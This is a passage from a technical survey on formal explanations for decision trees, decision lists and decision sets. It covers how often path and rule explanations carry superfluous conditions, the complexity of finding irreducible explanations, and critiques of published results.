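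Even in a tree with three leaves, a path can include a condition that the prediction doesn't need. Izza and colleagues (2020) give an example that predicts whether the weather suits tennis. The tree predicts "play" if the humidity is normal, and if the humidity is high it predicts "play" only when the sky is overcast. For a humid, overcast day, the path includes both conditions, but the overcast sky alone is enough to predict "play". By contrast, *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) includes a tree with four leaves where an explanation needs the whole path. The root tests whether x1 ≤ 2. If so, the tree tests whether x2 ≤ 3, and if not, whether x3 ≤ 1. For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 2, their program returns x1 ≤ 2 and x2 ≤ 3, which is the full path. The root test matters here because it determines whether the prediction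 depends on x2 or x3.

### Removing the superfluous conditions

A path guarantees its prediction because it conflicts with every path to another class. The deletion procedure from the previous section therefore becomes simple for a tree: a condition can go if the remaining ones still rule out every path to another class. The tic-tac-toe tree has three paths to class 0, and the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) conflicts with them on these features:

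| Path to class 0 | Features in conflict |
|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | {3} |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | {5} |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | {2, 5} |

Features 1 and 4 appear nowhere in the right-hand column, so we can drop them. We can also drop feature 2, because feature 5 also rules out the third path. Only feature 3 rules out the first path and only feature 5 rules out the second, so we keep both. The AXp is a minimal hitting set of the right-hand column, in the terms of the previous section.

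A program can do this without listing the paths. It walks down the tree from the root, taking every branch at a feature it has dropped and only the matching branches at a feature it has kept. If it reaches a leaf of another class, it restores the condition it just dropped. Each condition requires at most one walk over the tree, so the time grows with the number of nodes times the number of features. This is polynomial time, whereas the same check for many other models requires a solver for NP-hard problems. If a path tests a feature several times, as often happens with numeric features such as age, the program must drop or keep all those tests together.

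On an ordinary laptop, the 2020 program took an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the redundancy from a tree that had taken 70 seconds to train. For a faster learner with deeper trees, removing the redundancy took 0.29 seconds and training took 0.1 seconds. Izza and colleagues also express the task as a set of simple if-then constraints called Horn clauses. This version can include rules about impossible inputs if those rules are also Horn clauses, and the task can still be solved in polynomial time. Takemura and colleagues instead use a logic programming system because it makes it easier to state preferences between explanations and to list every explanation.

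Finding the smallest AXp is hard even for a tree. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) presents a theorem by Pablo Barceló and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can do this for every tree and input. Trees are therefore easy to explain only if one accepts an irreducible explanation that may not be the shortest.

*No silver bullet* claims that most decision makers could not find {3, 5} by inspecting the tic-tac-toe tree. The claim is untested. It is plausible for someone who looks only at the path, but a patient reader who knows the method can compare one input with three paths in a minute or two. For a tree with hundreds of leaves, the comparison is clearly better done by a program.

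### What would change the prediction

The table of conflicts also contains the contrastive explanations (CXps). Moving an input to a leaf of another class requires changing the features on which it conflicts with that leaf's path, so each row of the right-hand column lists changes that are enough to alter the prediction. We remove {2, 5} because it contains {5}, which leaves the CXps {3} and {5}. X would no longer be predicted to win without the bottom right square, or without the top right one.

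An input therefore has at most one CXp for each leaf of another class, and a program can list all of them in polynomial time. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, extend the contrast between the two kinds of explanation to trees with many classes and numeric features. They give an algorithm that lists the shortest contrastive explanations in time polynomial in the size of the output, whereas finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard. In this respect, a tree is better suited to answering "why not?" than "why?", because each leaf of another class already specifies a way to reach that class. *No silver bullet* objects that comparing all these ways and discarding the redundant ones takes more bookkeeping than the average person can manage. The amount of bookkeeping again depends mostly on how many leaves the tree has.

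### Explaining a leaf and explaining an input

A tree shows one reason for each prediction, but there may be many. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) contrasts this "direct reason" with the input's sufficient reasons, another name for AXps, and gives methods for counting them and listing the smallest. Some AXps use features that the path never tests. In the tic-tac-toe tree, the input (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) reaches its leaf through x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x4 = 1. It conflicts with the three paths to class 0 on features {2, 3}, {2, 4, 5} and {4, 5}. An AXp must contain at least one feature from each of these sets, so the AXps are {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. The path tests both features only for {2, 4}.

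The number of AXps can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Suppose a tree uses three yes-or-no features to sort cases into eight groups. For each group, it then tests two further features used only in that group, and predicts 1 if either of them is 1. The tree needs only 23 tests. If all sixteen of these further features are 1 in the input, we can guarantee the prediction without fixing the three features that determine the group, by fixing one feature from each of the eight pairs. There are 2^8 = 256 ways to do that, and each is an AXp with eight features. The path is also irreducible but has only four conditions, three for the group and one for the feature tested next. It is much shorter than most of the explanations a program might find, so it makes sense for the program to start from the path.

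Izza and colleagues define explanations for a path instead of an input. These use only the path's features and keep its conditions instead of the input's exact values. Their example is a tree that predicts whether a released prisoner will reoffend. For a person aged 25 with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the tree predicts reoffending, and would do so whatever the juvenile record. An AXp for this input fixes the age at 25 and the number of prior offences at two. The path explanation covers anyone aged 25 or under with two or three prior offences. It holds for everyone at that leaf, so one can compute it once and reuse it. The range could be wider still, because more than three prior offences would lead to the same prediction.

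Restricting attention to the path misses some AXps but never produces a false one. It can, however, give contrastive explanations (CXps) that are wrong for a particular input. For the path x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 1, the method gives the CXps {2} and {4}, because changing either feature can alter the prediction for some inputs at that leaf. But for the input (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), the tree still predicts a win if X loses only the top left square or only the bottom left. The CXps of that input are {2, 3} and {4, 5}. A person who wants to know how to get a different decision therefore needs an explanation of their own case, since one for the leaf may leave out changes they would have to make.

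### How often real trees have redundant paths

In 2020, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two learners, IAI and ITI, and published detailed results for 30 of the datasets. IAI is a commercial product from the company Interpretable AI that aims to produce optimal, readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. ITI is an older method that grows trees step by step, and they used it with pruning, which cuts back branches to keep the tree small. They checked every path for superfluous conditions and, if they found any, computed one AXp to see how many conditions could be removed.

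On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in IAI trees and 46.9 per cent in ITI trees were redundant. The results varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Learner | Paths | Redundant paths | Feature space they cover | Average redundancy of those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluations | IAI | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| | ITI | 29 | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Census incomes | IAI | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
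| | ITI | 255 | 75% | 91% | 22% |
| Spam email | IAI | 32 | 37% | 12% | 19% |
| | ITI | 72 | 76% | 98% | 25% |
| Heart disease | IAI | 22 | 36% | 18% | 22% |
| | ITI | 8 | 87% | 81% | 34% |
| Handwritten digits | IAI | 61 | 0% | 0% | – |
| | ITI | 469 | 25% | 86% | 11% |
| Printed letters | IAI | 64 | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| | ITI | 2,429 | 6% | 7% | 9% |

Even a small tree can have mostly redundant paths. Seven of the eight paths in the ITI tree for heart disease are redundant. The figures for letters and digits are probably low because there are many classes. With 26 possible letters, the branches that a condition rules out seldom all lead to the same letter as the path itself.

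On average, redundant paths cover 20.1 per cent of the feature space for IAI trees and 37.7 per cent for ITI trees, so for most possible inputs the average tree's path is already irreducible. The paper's conclusion that these trees cannot give a succinct explanation for "the vast majority" of inputs is true of some trees in the table, but not of the average. These figures give every possible input equal weight, and real emails or patients may cluster at leaves with more or less redundancy. When an IAI path is redundant, typically about a quarter of its conditions are superfluous, which means one or two in a path of at most six.

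Deep trees can contain far more redundancy. In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues examined paths from six large ITI trees. One path in a thyroid tree contained 40 tests, but its AXps had five or six features. In a tree with 9,969 nodes, a path of 48 tests had an AXp with nine features. Part of this reduction comes from counting several tests of one feature as one feature. One of the census income paths has 16 tests although the data contain only 12 features, so at least four of its tests repeat a feature. A reader could merge such tests without any theory of explanation, for instance by replacing "over 30" and "over 40" with "over 40".

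The 2022 paper also examines 24 example trees that other researchers had published in textbooks, surveys and similar works. Every tree had at least one redundant path, and the share of redundant paths ranged from 11 to 80 per cent. The opening example in the 1984 book that introduced CART has four paths, two of them redundant. In a 20-leaf tree from a medical application, 13 paths were redundant, and together they covered 63 per cent of the feature space. Eight of the 24 trees have just three leaves, and each has exactly one redundant path, as expected from their shape.

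Algorithms that search for optimal sparse trees can still produce redundant paths. On Monk 2, a small dataset on which Rudin and colleagues compared CART with GOSDT, 10 of CART's 16 paths were redundant, as were 5 of GOSDT's 9. GOSDT produced the better tree, with fewer paths to read, but its redundant paths covered 48 per cent of the feature space, against 22 per cent for CART's. Sparse optimisation limits the number of leaves in the whole tree, which does not guarantee that each path is irreducible.

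### How much the redundancy matters

Marques-Silva concedes that a redundant path explanation is still correct, and that someone might accept redundancy in a small tree. He replies that if redundancy were acceptable, one could just as well report all the features. This comparison is unfair to shallow trees. The spam data have 57 features, and the IAI tree for them uses at most six on any path, so every path already leaves out at least 51. Computing an AXp typically removes one more from a redundant path. The argument is much stronger for deep trees, because an explanation with five features may be usable when a path of 40 tests is not.

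If the AXps are still too long, they can be shortened further by requiring them to hold only with high probability. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), explanations for large trees trained on the spam data shrank from ten features to five on average and still held for more than 95 per cent of matching inputs. Whether the exceptions are acceptable depends on the use. For example, a bank could give a refused customer a reason that also fits a few applicants it would approve.

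### Training trees for short explanations

All these methods shorten explanations after training. In *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, Souza, Cicalese and colleagues make short explanations a goal of training itself. They propose a measure called explanation size, the number of features needed to explain how the tree classifies an example. Earlier work mostly tried to limit the tree's size or depth, but a tree that is good by one measure can be poor by another. For instance, a path that tests age five times is deep but involves only one feature.

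Souza and colleagues work out the best guarantees possible for a tree's explanation size and depth together, and use them to obtain polynomial-time algorithms that keep each within a factor of order log n of its minimum, either on average or in the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better order of approximation. By the standards of such guarantees, explanations can be kept short without making the tree much deeper, although a factor of log n still allows trees several times worse than the best.

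However, training cannot remove redundant conditions from every path. Any exact tree for "x1 OR x2 OR … OR xm" contains a path with m conditions, only one of which is needed to explain the prediction. A decision set can express the same function with m rules of one condition each, so any rule that applies gives a reason that cannot be shortened.

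## Reading an explanation off a decision list

The function x1 OR x2 OR … OR xm is much less of a problem for a decision list than for a tree. The list needs one rule for each feature, "if xi = 1 then 1", and a default of 0. When xm is the only feature with the value 1, the last of these rules *fires*, meaning that it is the first rule whose condition holds. Its single condition is an irreducible reason for the prediction because all the earlier rules predict the same class. In many lists the earlier rules predict a different class, and then the condition of the rule that fires may not be sufficient for the prediction. A path through a well-formed tree can include unnecessary conditions, but it is always sufficient.

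### Why the rule that fires is not enough

Suppose a stricter lender uses the same three features as before: a past default (x1), a steady income (x2) and a guarantor (x3). Its list, in which 1 means approval, is as follows:

1. IF x1 = 1 THEN **0**
2. ELSE IF x2 = 1 AND x3 = 1 THEN **1**
3. ELSE IF x2 = 1 THEN **1**
4. ELSE **0**

Rule 2 fires for an applicant with no past default, a steady income and a guarantor, represented by the point (0, 1, 1). The rule's condition, that the applicant has a steady income and a guarantor, is not a sufficient explanation, because rule 1 refuses everyone with a past default, including people who have both. To get a sufficient set, we have to add x1 = 0, which keeps rule 1 from firing.

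These three conditions guarantee approval, but one of them is superfluous. Without a guarantor, the same applicant would fail rule 2 and go on to rule 3, which also approves. That leaves {1, 2}, from which we can remove nothing more:

| Conditions kept | An input that meets them but gets 0 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | (1, 1, 1), by rule 1 | no |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | none | yes |
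| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | none | **yes** |
| x1 = 0 | (0, 0, 1), by the default | no |
| x2 = 1 | (1, 1, 1), by rule 1 | no |

The AXp contains a feature that is not in rule 2 and omits a feature that is in rule 2. A reader needs the rules above rule 2 to make the explanation correct, and those below to make it irreducible.

Researchers who prefer unordered rules also object that interpreting a rule in a list usually requires considering the earlier ones (*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, 2024). *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) says that the explanation of a single prediction must contain the rule that fires and all the rules before it, which becomes incomprehensible when there are many. This overstates the problem for lists that predict classes, because a reader can ignore earlier rules that predict the same class and needs only one failed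 condition to exclude each of the others. The objection is stronger for lists in which each rule gives its own probability, because almost every earlier rule would produce a different output.

### A procedure for doing it by hand

*No silver bullet* proposes a procedure that a person could follow without a program:

1. Take every feature in the condition of the rule that fires. (A default has no condition, so it contributes nothing.)
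2. In each earlier rule that predicts another class, find the first condition that the input fails, and add its feature.

The result is always a sufficient set. Any other input with the same values on these features also meets the condition of the rule that fired, so the list stops at that rule or an earlier one. The input also fails every earlier rule that predicts another class, so if the list stops earlier, the prediction is the same.

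The result may still contain superfluous conditions, because the procedure ignores the later rules. For the applicant above it gives {1, 2, 3}. It also chooses a failed condition by its position in the rule, when a different choice might lead to a shorter explanation. Marques-Silva discusses a list in which both problems arise:

1. IF x1 = 1 AND x3 = 1 THEN **1**
2. ELSE IF x2 = 1 AND x4 = 1 AND x6 = 1 THEN **0**
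3. ELSE IF x1 = 0 AND x3 = 1 THEN **1**
4. ELSE IF x4 = 1 AND x6 = 1 THEN **0**
5. ELSE IF x1 = 0 AND x3 = 0 THEN **1**
6. ELSE IF x6 = 1 THEN **0**
7. ELSE **1**

For the input (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), rule 2 fires and predicts 0. The input fails both conditions of rule 1, so either x1 = 0 or x3 = 0 is enough to exclude that rule. Marques-Silva chooses x3 = 0, which gives {2, 3, 4, 6}. Feature 2 is then unnecessary because x3 = 0 also excludes rule 3, so an input that fails rule 2 goes on to rule 4, which also predicts 0. The AXp is therefore {3, 4, 6}.

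In the hand procedure, we choose x1 = 0 instead because that condition comes first, which gives {1, 2, 4, 6}. This set is already irreducible. If we dropped feature 2, an input with x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 could reach rule 3 and get the prediction 1. Marques-Silva calls feature 2 irrelevant here, but it is relevant by his own definition because it occurs in an AXp. The explanation therefore has three or four features, depending on which failed condition we choose.

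An AXp may even share no features with the rule that fired. If all six features are 0, rule 5 fires and the prediction is 1. The hand procedure takes features 1 and 3 from rule 5, feature 2 from rule 2 and feature 4 from rule 4. Of these, features 1 and 4 are enough to guarantee the prediction. But x6 = 0 is also enough by itself, because every rule that predicts 0 requires x6 = 1. *No silver bullet* identifies both AXps, but wrongly states that the default fires for this input and that the prediction is 0. Because specialists made these errors on a list of only seven rules, their claim that the average decision maker would struggle is more plausible.

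The share of superfluous conditions can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. Suppose rule 1 predicts 1 if x1, …, xm are all 1, rule 2 predicts 1 if x1 = 1, and the default is 0. When every feature is 1, the procedure lists all m features, but x1 = 1 is enough. This is less damaging than the corresponding result for trees, because rule 1 can be deleted without changing any prediction, whereas an exact tree for x1 OR … OR xm must contain a long path.

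Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's conjecture that every hand procedure leaves superfluous conditions on some list is false if taken literally. A person could drop one feature at a time and check every possible input at each step, which always produces an AXp but may take centuries. For procedures that finish in polynomial time, the conjecture follows from the next result, unless P = NP.

### Why finding an irreducible reason is hard

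Going through a tree's branches once is enough to check whether a set of features is sufficient for a prediction. The check is harder for a list, because a counterexample must satisfy a rule that predicts another class and also fail every earlier rule that would give the original prediction. To fail a rule, it must fail at least one of the rule's conditions, and the condition chosen for one rule may conflict with the condition chosen for another. With 30 earlier rules of three conditions each, there are 3^30, or about 200 trillion, ways to choose one condition to fail from each rule.

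*No silver bullet* proves that there is no general shortcut unless P = NP. It shows that a list can encode satisfiability. The published proof uses an extra feature and some additional rules, but a simpler list conveys the idea. Take the formula

(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c) AND (NOT b OR NOT c).

Each part in brackets is called a clause. We turn each clause into a rule that fires when the clause is false:

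1. IF a = 0 AND b = 0 THEN **0**
2. ELSE IF a = 1 AND c = 0 THEN **0**
3. ELSE IF b = 1 AND c = 1 THEN **0**
4. ELSE **1**

The input a = b = c = 0 makes the first clause false, so rule 1 fires and the prediction is 0. To change the prediction to 1, we need an input that makes all three clauses true, so that none of the first three rules fires. The prediction can therefore change exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Here, changing b to 1 is enough.

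The same translation works for formulas with thousands of clauses. When each clause has three literals, satisfiability is NP-hard (with two, as in this small example, it is easy). A fast method for deciding whether a list's prediction can change would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly, so this problem is NP-hard too. A proposed change is quick to check by running the list on the new input. The problem is therefore *NP-complete*, which means that it is NP-hard and its proposed solutions are quick to check.

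Finding an AXp is at least as hard as deciding whether any change to the input can alter the prediction. If no change can, the empty set is sufficient and is the only AXp. Otherwise every AXp contains at least one feature. Once we have an AXp, we can therefore tell whether the prediction can change by checking whether the AXp is empty. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had already shown in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) that AXps are hard to compute for decision lists.

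AXps remain hard to find even when we know that a list's prediction can change. A single record with a different prediction is enough to show this for any list except one that gives everyone the same prediction, which would be useless and which the definition of a classifier in *No silver bullet* excludes. If we add the rule "if w = 1 then 1" to the top of the list above and let the input have w = 0, the list certainly makes both predictions. Every AXp must then contain w, because changing w alone changes the prediction. If the formula is unsatisfiable, {w} is the only AXp, whereas if it is satisfiable, every AXp contains another feature as well, so finding one AXp still reveals whether the formula is satisfiable.

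### What a SAT solver does with a list

Explaining a decision list can amount to solving a satisfiability problem, so a SAT solver is the natural tool for carrying out each check in the deletion procedure.

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, describes the close relationship between explanation and satisfiability. A logical description of the model and the values of all the features in a case together contradict the statement that the prediction is different. An AXp is a minimal set of feature values that keeps the contradiction, and a CXp is a minimal set whose removal ends it. Finding such sets is a standard task in satisfiability research, so explanation programs can use existing algorithms.

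In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used a SAT solver to find explanations for 360 lists that the CN2 algorithm had learned from 72 datasets. CN2, which dates from 1989, builds a list greedily by learning one rule, setting aside the cases it covers, and repeating. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the program found all the explanations within the time limit. Finding explanations is NP-hard, so some other lists would probably take any solver too long.

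Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think people should still consider using trees and lists, partly because programs can compute explanations for them efficiently. The usual argument for these models is that they need no explaining.

### How many conditions are superfluous in practice

The experiment in *No silver bullet* measures how much of a hand-made explanation one can remove. It covers decision trees and decision lists, and reuses public datasets from the two earlier studies. ITI and Interpretable AI, the two learners that Izza and colleagues had used, produced the trees. Interpretable AI's trees were limited to a depth of six in one run and eight in another. CN2 produced the lists.

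For every record in a dataset, a program first built the explanation a person might read off the model, which was the path explanation for a tree and the result of the hand procedure for a list. The program then removed conditions until it reached an AXp. The redundancy is the share of conditions it removed. This AXp may not be the smallest, so using the smallest one instead would give the same redundancy or a higher figure.

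Marques-Silva and Ignatiev then calculated the lowest, average and highest redundancy for each dataset, and plotted the datasets in increasing order. The lowest figure was zero for many datasets, so at least one record in each had an explanation with nothing to remove. The highest figures reached 80 to 100 per cent. At 100 per cent, no feature is needed because the model makes the same prediction for every input.

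The most quoted redundancy figures, about 60 per cent for the Interpretable AI trees and about 50 per cent for the CN2 lists, are averages for the dataset on which each did worst. For the lists, this means that one could drop about half of the conditions in an average explanation on that dataset, and fewer on all the others. The worst average for ITI trees was higher than either figure. None of these figures describes a typical dataset, and the article does not report an average over all of them. The discussion section includes the claim that redundancy exceeds 50 per cent in "many of the examples considered". That may be true of individual records, but the highest dataset average for lists was only about 50 per cent.

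The 2023 figures come from actual records, so an explanation that applies to many people counts more than one that applies to few. In this respect the experiment improves on the previous section's tree measurements, which weighted every point in the feature space equally.

For lists, the result also depends on the hand procedure. Suppose three earlier rules all end with "age over 50", and the input fails that condition. A reader who notices this can exclude all three rules with one feature, while someone who always takes the first failed condition in each rule may end up with three. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev chose the first failed condition because that strategy is simple enough for a person to use, but they did not observe how people read lists. The 50 per cent figure therefore measures the waste in one plausible way of reading a list.

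Every redundancy check took a small fraction of a second on a laptop, far below the 30-minute limit. The article also includes a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, which was not available in a form that a program could analyse. Its longest paths have 19 tests, and the researchers found by inspection that at least ten of the tests on one of these paths were superfluous. Experts can evidently remove many superfluous tests by hand, though they can't be sure they have found them all.

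### Whether the hardness matters for short lists

*No silver bullet* concludes that it is unrealistic to expect people to answer "why not?" for lists, because the problem is NP-complete. But NP-completeness describes how the work may grow as lists get longer, so it doesn't show that the question is too hard for any particular list, whose length is fixed. A list of 2,055 rules would also be too much for a person even if a polynomial-time method existed.

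The number of rules matters most for how hard it is to find an AXp for a decision list. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) find that the problem remains hard when every rule is short but becomes tractable when there are few rules. A few short rules are easy to handle because an input can fail them all in only a few ways.

The list that CORELS learned from the Broward County records has three rules that predict arrest: for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Because all three rules make the same prediction, the condition of whichever rule applies is enough to guarantee it. No part of that condition can be dropped. For a man of 19, for example, the explanation is his age and sex, and neither is enough alone.

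When the prediction is no arrest, the reader has to exclude all three rules. For a 40-year-old man with one prior offence, age excludes the first two rules and prior offences exclude the third, so the hand procedure gives {age, prior offences}, which is irreducible. The procedure produces a superfluous condition for only one group, women aged 18 to 20 with at most one prior offence. It uses sex to exclude the first rule, age to exclude the second and prior offences to exclude the third. But having so few prior offences also excludes the second rule, so age is superfluous, which a careful reader could notice without a solver.

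The published experiments hardly cover lists of this kind. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* left out sparse lists because they were too short to be of interest. That was reasonable in a test of solvers, but it means the redundancy of CN2 lists is not evidence about the models Rudin recommends. The Broward example does not generalize to every short list either, since the lender's list at the start of this section has only four rules and its rule 2 still misleads. Quoting only the rule that fires can give a wrong or redundant explanation even when the list is short, but a person can then realistically find and correct the mistake.

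There is no agreed length at which reading an explanation off a decision list stops being realistic. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) remarks that lists of more than about ten rules can become surprisingly daunting, and that with more than a handful, even finding the rules that share a condition takes effort and invites errors. A reader must find these shared conditions to exclude several earlier rules with one feature. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva writes that proposals to use interpretable models instead of complex ones have been "largely discredited". For lists, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a reader can explain a short list by looking beyond the rule that fired but needs a program to explain a long one.

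The design of a list can also reduce the work of reading an explanation. *Falling Rule Lists* (2014) describes a method that orders rules from highest estimated risk to lowest, so a doctor who cares only about the patients in most danger can read the first few rules and stop. Because of this order, a patient who meets a rule's condition always gets an estimate at least as high as that rule's, either from that rule or from an earlier one. The condition of the rule that fires is therefore enough to explain why the estimate is at least that high, and the reader needs the earlier rules only to explain why it is not higher.

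## Reading an explanation off a decision set

A rule in a decision set fires whenever its condition holds, so a reader should be able to understand it on its own, unlike a rule in a decision list, which depends on the rules above it. In *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) therefore regard decision sets as easier to explain than trees or lists. They write that if a rule fires, it is the only explanation required.

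One of their examples shows how well this can work:

- IF A = 1 THEN **1**
- IF B = 0 AND C = 1 THEN **1**
- IF A = 0 AND B = 1 THEN **0**
- IF A = 0 AND C = 0 THEN **0**

Whichever rule fires, its condition guarantees the prediction, and no part of that condition can be dropped without losing the guarantee. If A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, the first two rules both fire, and each gives a separate AXp. Because its rules are independent, the set is longer than an equivalent list. The list (if A = 1 then 1, else if B = 1 then 0, else if C = 1 then 1, else 0) has three tests, compared with seven in the set.

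The example works because every input satisfies at least one rule and no input satisfies rules for both classes. Many decision sets lack one or both of these properties.

### When rules disagree or none applies

Suppose a lender has only two rules:

- IF guarantor THEN **approve**
- IF past default THEN **refuse**

Suppose a lender's decision set has two rules: approve applicants with a guarantor, and refuse applicants with a past default. An applicant with a guarantor and a past default satisfies both rules, so the lender needs a way to settle the conflict. If refusal wins, having a guarantor is not sufficient for approval, even for an applicant with a clean record who satisfies only the first rule. The full reason for her approval is that she has a guarantor and no past default. Negative overlap, in which rules with different outcomes cover the same case, therefore also affects the explanations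 for applicants who satisfy only one rule. An applicant with neither a guarantor nor a past default satisfies no rule, so there is no condition to read as an explanation.

*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* argues that the usual ways of settling conflicts between rules bring back an order that the reader cannot see. In its example, one rule gives flights in winter snow a 72 per cent chance of delay, and another gives evening flights from large hubs a 35 per cent chance. An evening flight from a large hub in December snow meets both conditions. If the model ranks the snow rule higher, the 35 per cent applies only when no higher-ranked rule does, but the printed set shows neither this exception nor the ranking, whereas a decision list shows its order.

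For such a flight, the method proposed there predicts the delay rate among all flights that meet at least one of the two conditions. Each rule can still be read as written, but the prediction for this flight comes from neither. Training favours sets in which overlapping rules give similar probabilities, so that any of them approximately explains the prediction.

Another solution is to write rules for only one class, as in the lender's original set, where two rules approve and the default refuses. Such rules cannot conflict. Yu and colleagues object that explaining the default class then requires negating all the rules. However, as with a list, one failed condition from each rule is enough. The AXp {2, 3}, no income and no guarantor, prevents both approval rules from applying.

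Default predictions are easier for a program to explain than predictions made by a rule. If there is no negative overlap and every combination of feature values is possible, a set of features is sufficient for the default class exactly when it contradicts every rule for another class. A program can check this as quickly as it can compare an input with the paths of a tree. Shortening the condition of a rule that fires can be much harder. The list that encoded a satisfiability problem in the previous section is also a decision set without negative overlap, because all its rules except the default predict 0 and their order makes no difference. The rule that fires is always a sufficient reason for 0, but reducing such a rule to an AXp is NP-hard in general.

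### Training a set to avoid overlap

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, made low overlap one of the goals of training. Their method first collects combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1 per cent of the records. It then searches for the collection of rules with the best weighted score on seven criteria:

- few rules
- few conditions
- little overlap between rules for the same class
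- little overlap between rules for different classes
- at least one rule for every class
- few records that a rule covers but misclassifies
- many records that at least one rule classifies correctly

Finding the best collection is NP-hard, so they use a local search that guarantees an expected score of at least about two fifths of the maximum. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because five of the criteria are penalties subtracted from a constant, so a set with no rules gets the maximum score on all five.

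On the records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases, the method produced 12 rules averaging 3.2 conditions each. A version of CN2 that learns sets produced 38 rules averaging 9.8 conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method's overlap score was 0.09 and CN2's was 0.12, a smaller difference than Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest when they call the overlap "much smaller". The shorter set predicted somewhat less well, scoring 61.2 against 64.8 on a measure where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. In a test discussed in a later section, students understood these sets better than lists.

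Lakkaraju and colleagues also removed parts of the score to see what each contributed. Without the overlap criteria, overlap rose to 0.16 and predictive performance hardly changed. Without the criteria for few rules and conditions, overlap fell to 0.04, but the average rule grew to 6.9 conditions. Keeping rules short makes overlap harder to avoid, because two rules exclude each other only if their conditions contradict on some feature, and short rules have few conditions.

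The published example has seven rules for lung cancer, depression and diabetes. No two conditions contradict each other, because one requires that the patient have no insurance and all the others require a "yes" or set a lower limit. A single patient could therefore satisfy all seven rules, so all 16 pairs of rules for different diseases overlap. Some of these conflicts can arise with ordinary patients. For example, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body mass index above the limit satisfies one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes.

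The training score can miss such conflicts because it counts only training records that satisfy both rules. *No silver bullet* credits this observation to *A SAT-Based Approach to Learn Explainable Decision Sets* (2018), which uses a solver to guarantee that rules for different classes never overlap. The resulting sets can still have no rule for some inputs, so they need a default or make no prediction there.

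When several rules fire, Lakkaraju and colleagues use the one with the best F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right with how much of its class it finds. When none fires, they predict the most common class. Together, these two cases accounted for between 14 and 22 per cent of predictions, although Lakkaraju and colleagues describe both as infrequent. In the medical data, no rule fired for 13 per cent of patients, so their diagnoses came with no printed reason.

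### When a rule that fires is an AXp

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, work out when a person can read a correct and irreducible explanation off a decision set. They test for negative overlap on all possible inputs rather than on the training data. For each pair of rules with different predictions, a SAT solver searches for an input that satisfies both rules' conditions and any known constraints, such as that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000.

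They call a literal redundant if dropping it from its rule leaves unchanged the inputs that the rules for each class cover. Their example has four rules and the constraint that people have a salary exactly when they are 18 or over:

- R1: IF salary > 0 AND size ≠ 140 AND age > 10 AND colour = blue AND weight > 80 THEN **1**
- R2: IF salary > 0 AND size = 140 THEN **1**
- R3: IF salary > 0 AND weight > 90 THEN **1**
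- R4: IF size > 120 AND weight < 85 THEN **0**

In R1, "age > 10" is *locally redundant*, meaning that the rest of the rule already implies it, because anyone with a salary is at least 18. The literal "size ≠ 140" is *globally redundant*. Dropping it would extend R1 to some people of size 140 with a salary, but R2 already puts them in class 1. Siala and colleagues also mistakenly call the whole of R3 redundant, but someone with a salary, a weight of 95, a size of 150 and the colour red satisfies R3 and no other rule.

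R1 and R4 overlap negatively. A person with a salary, the colour blue, a size of 130 and a weight of 82 satisfies both. R3 and R4 cannot both apply to the same person, because R3 requires a weight above 90 and R4 requires a weight below 85.

Their main result is that a rule's features are a sufficient set if the rule fires and has no negative overlap with any other rule, and that they are an AXp if the whole decision set also has no negative overlap and the rule has no redundant literal.

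The result covers only conditions that fix a feature at one value, such as "colour = blue". When conditions use thresholds, a rule's features are still sufficient but may not be irreducible. Suppose one rule predicts 1 for people over 50 with a low income, another predicts 1 for people over 70, and the default is 0. Neither rule has a redundant literal. But for an 80-year-old with a low income, age alone is enough to predict 1, so the first rule includes income unnecessarily.

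### What the result needs when there is a default

Default rules cause another difficulty, as a small set shows:

- IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 THEN **1**
- IF x1 = 0 AND x3 = 1 THEN **0**
- Otherwise **1**

The two rules cannot both fire, because they require different values of x1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first rule fires, and its features are {1, 2}. But x1 = 1 alone guarantees the prediction 1, because it excludes the second rule, and the first rule and the default both predict 1.

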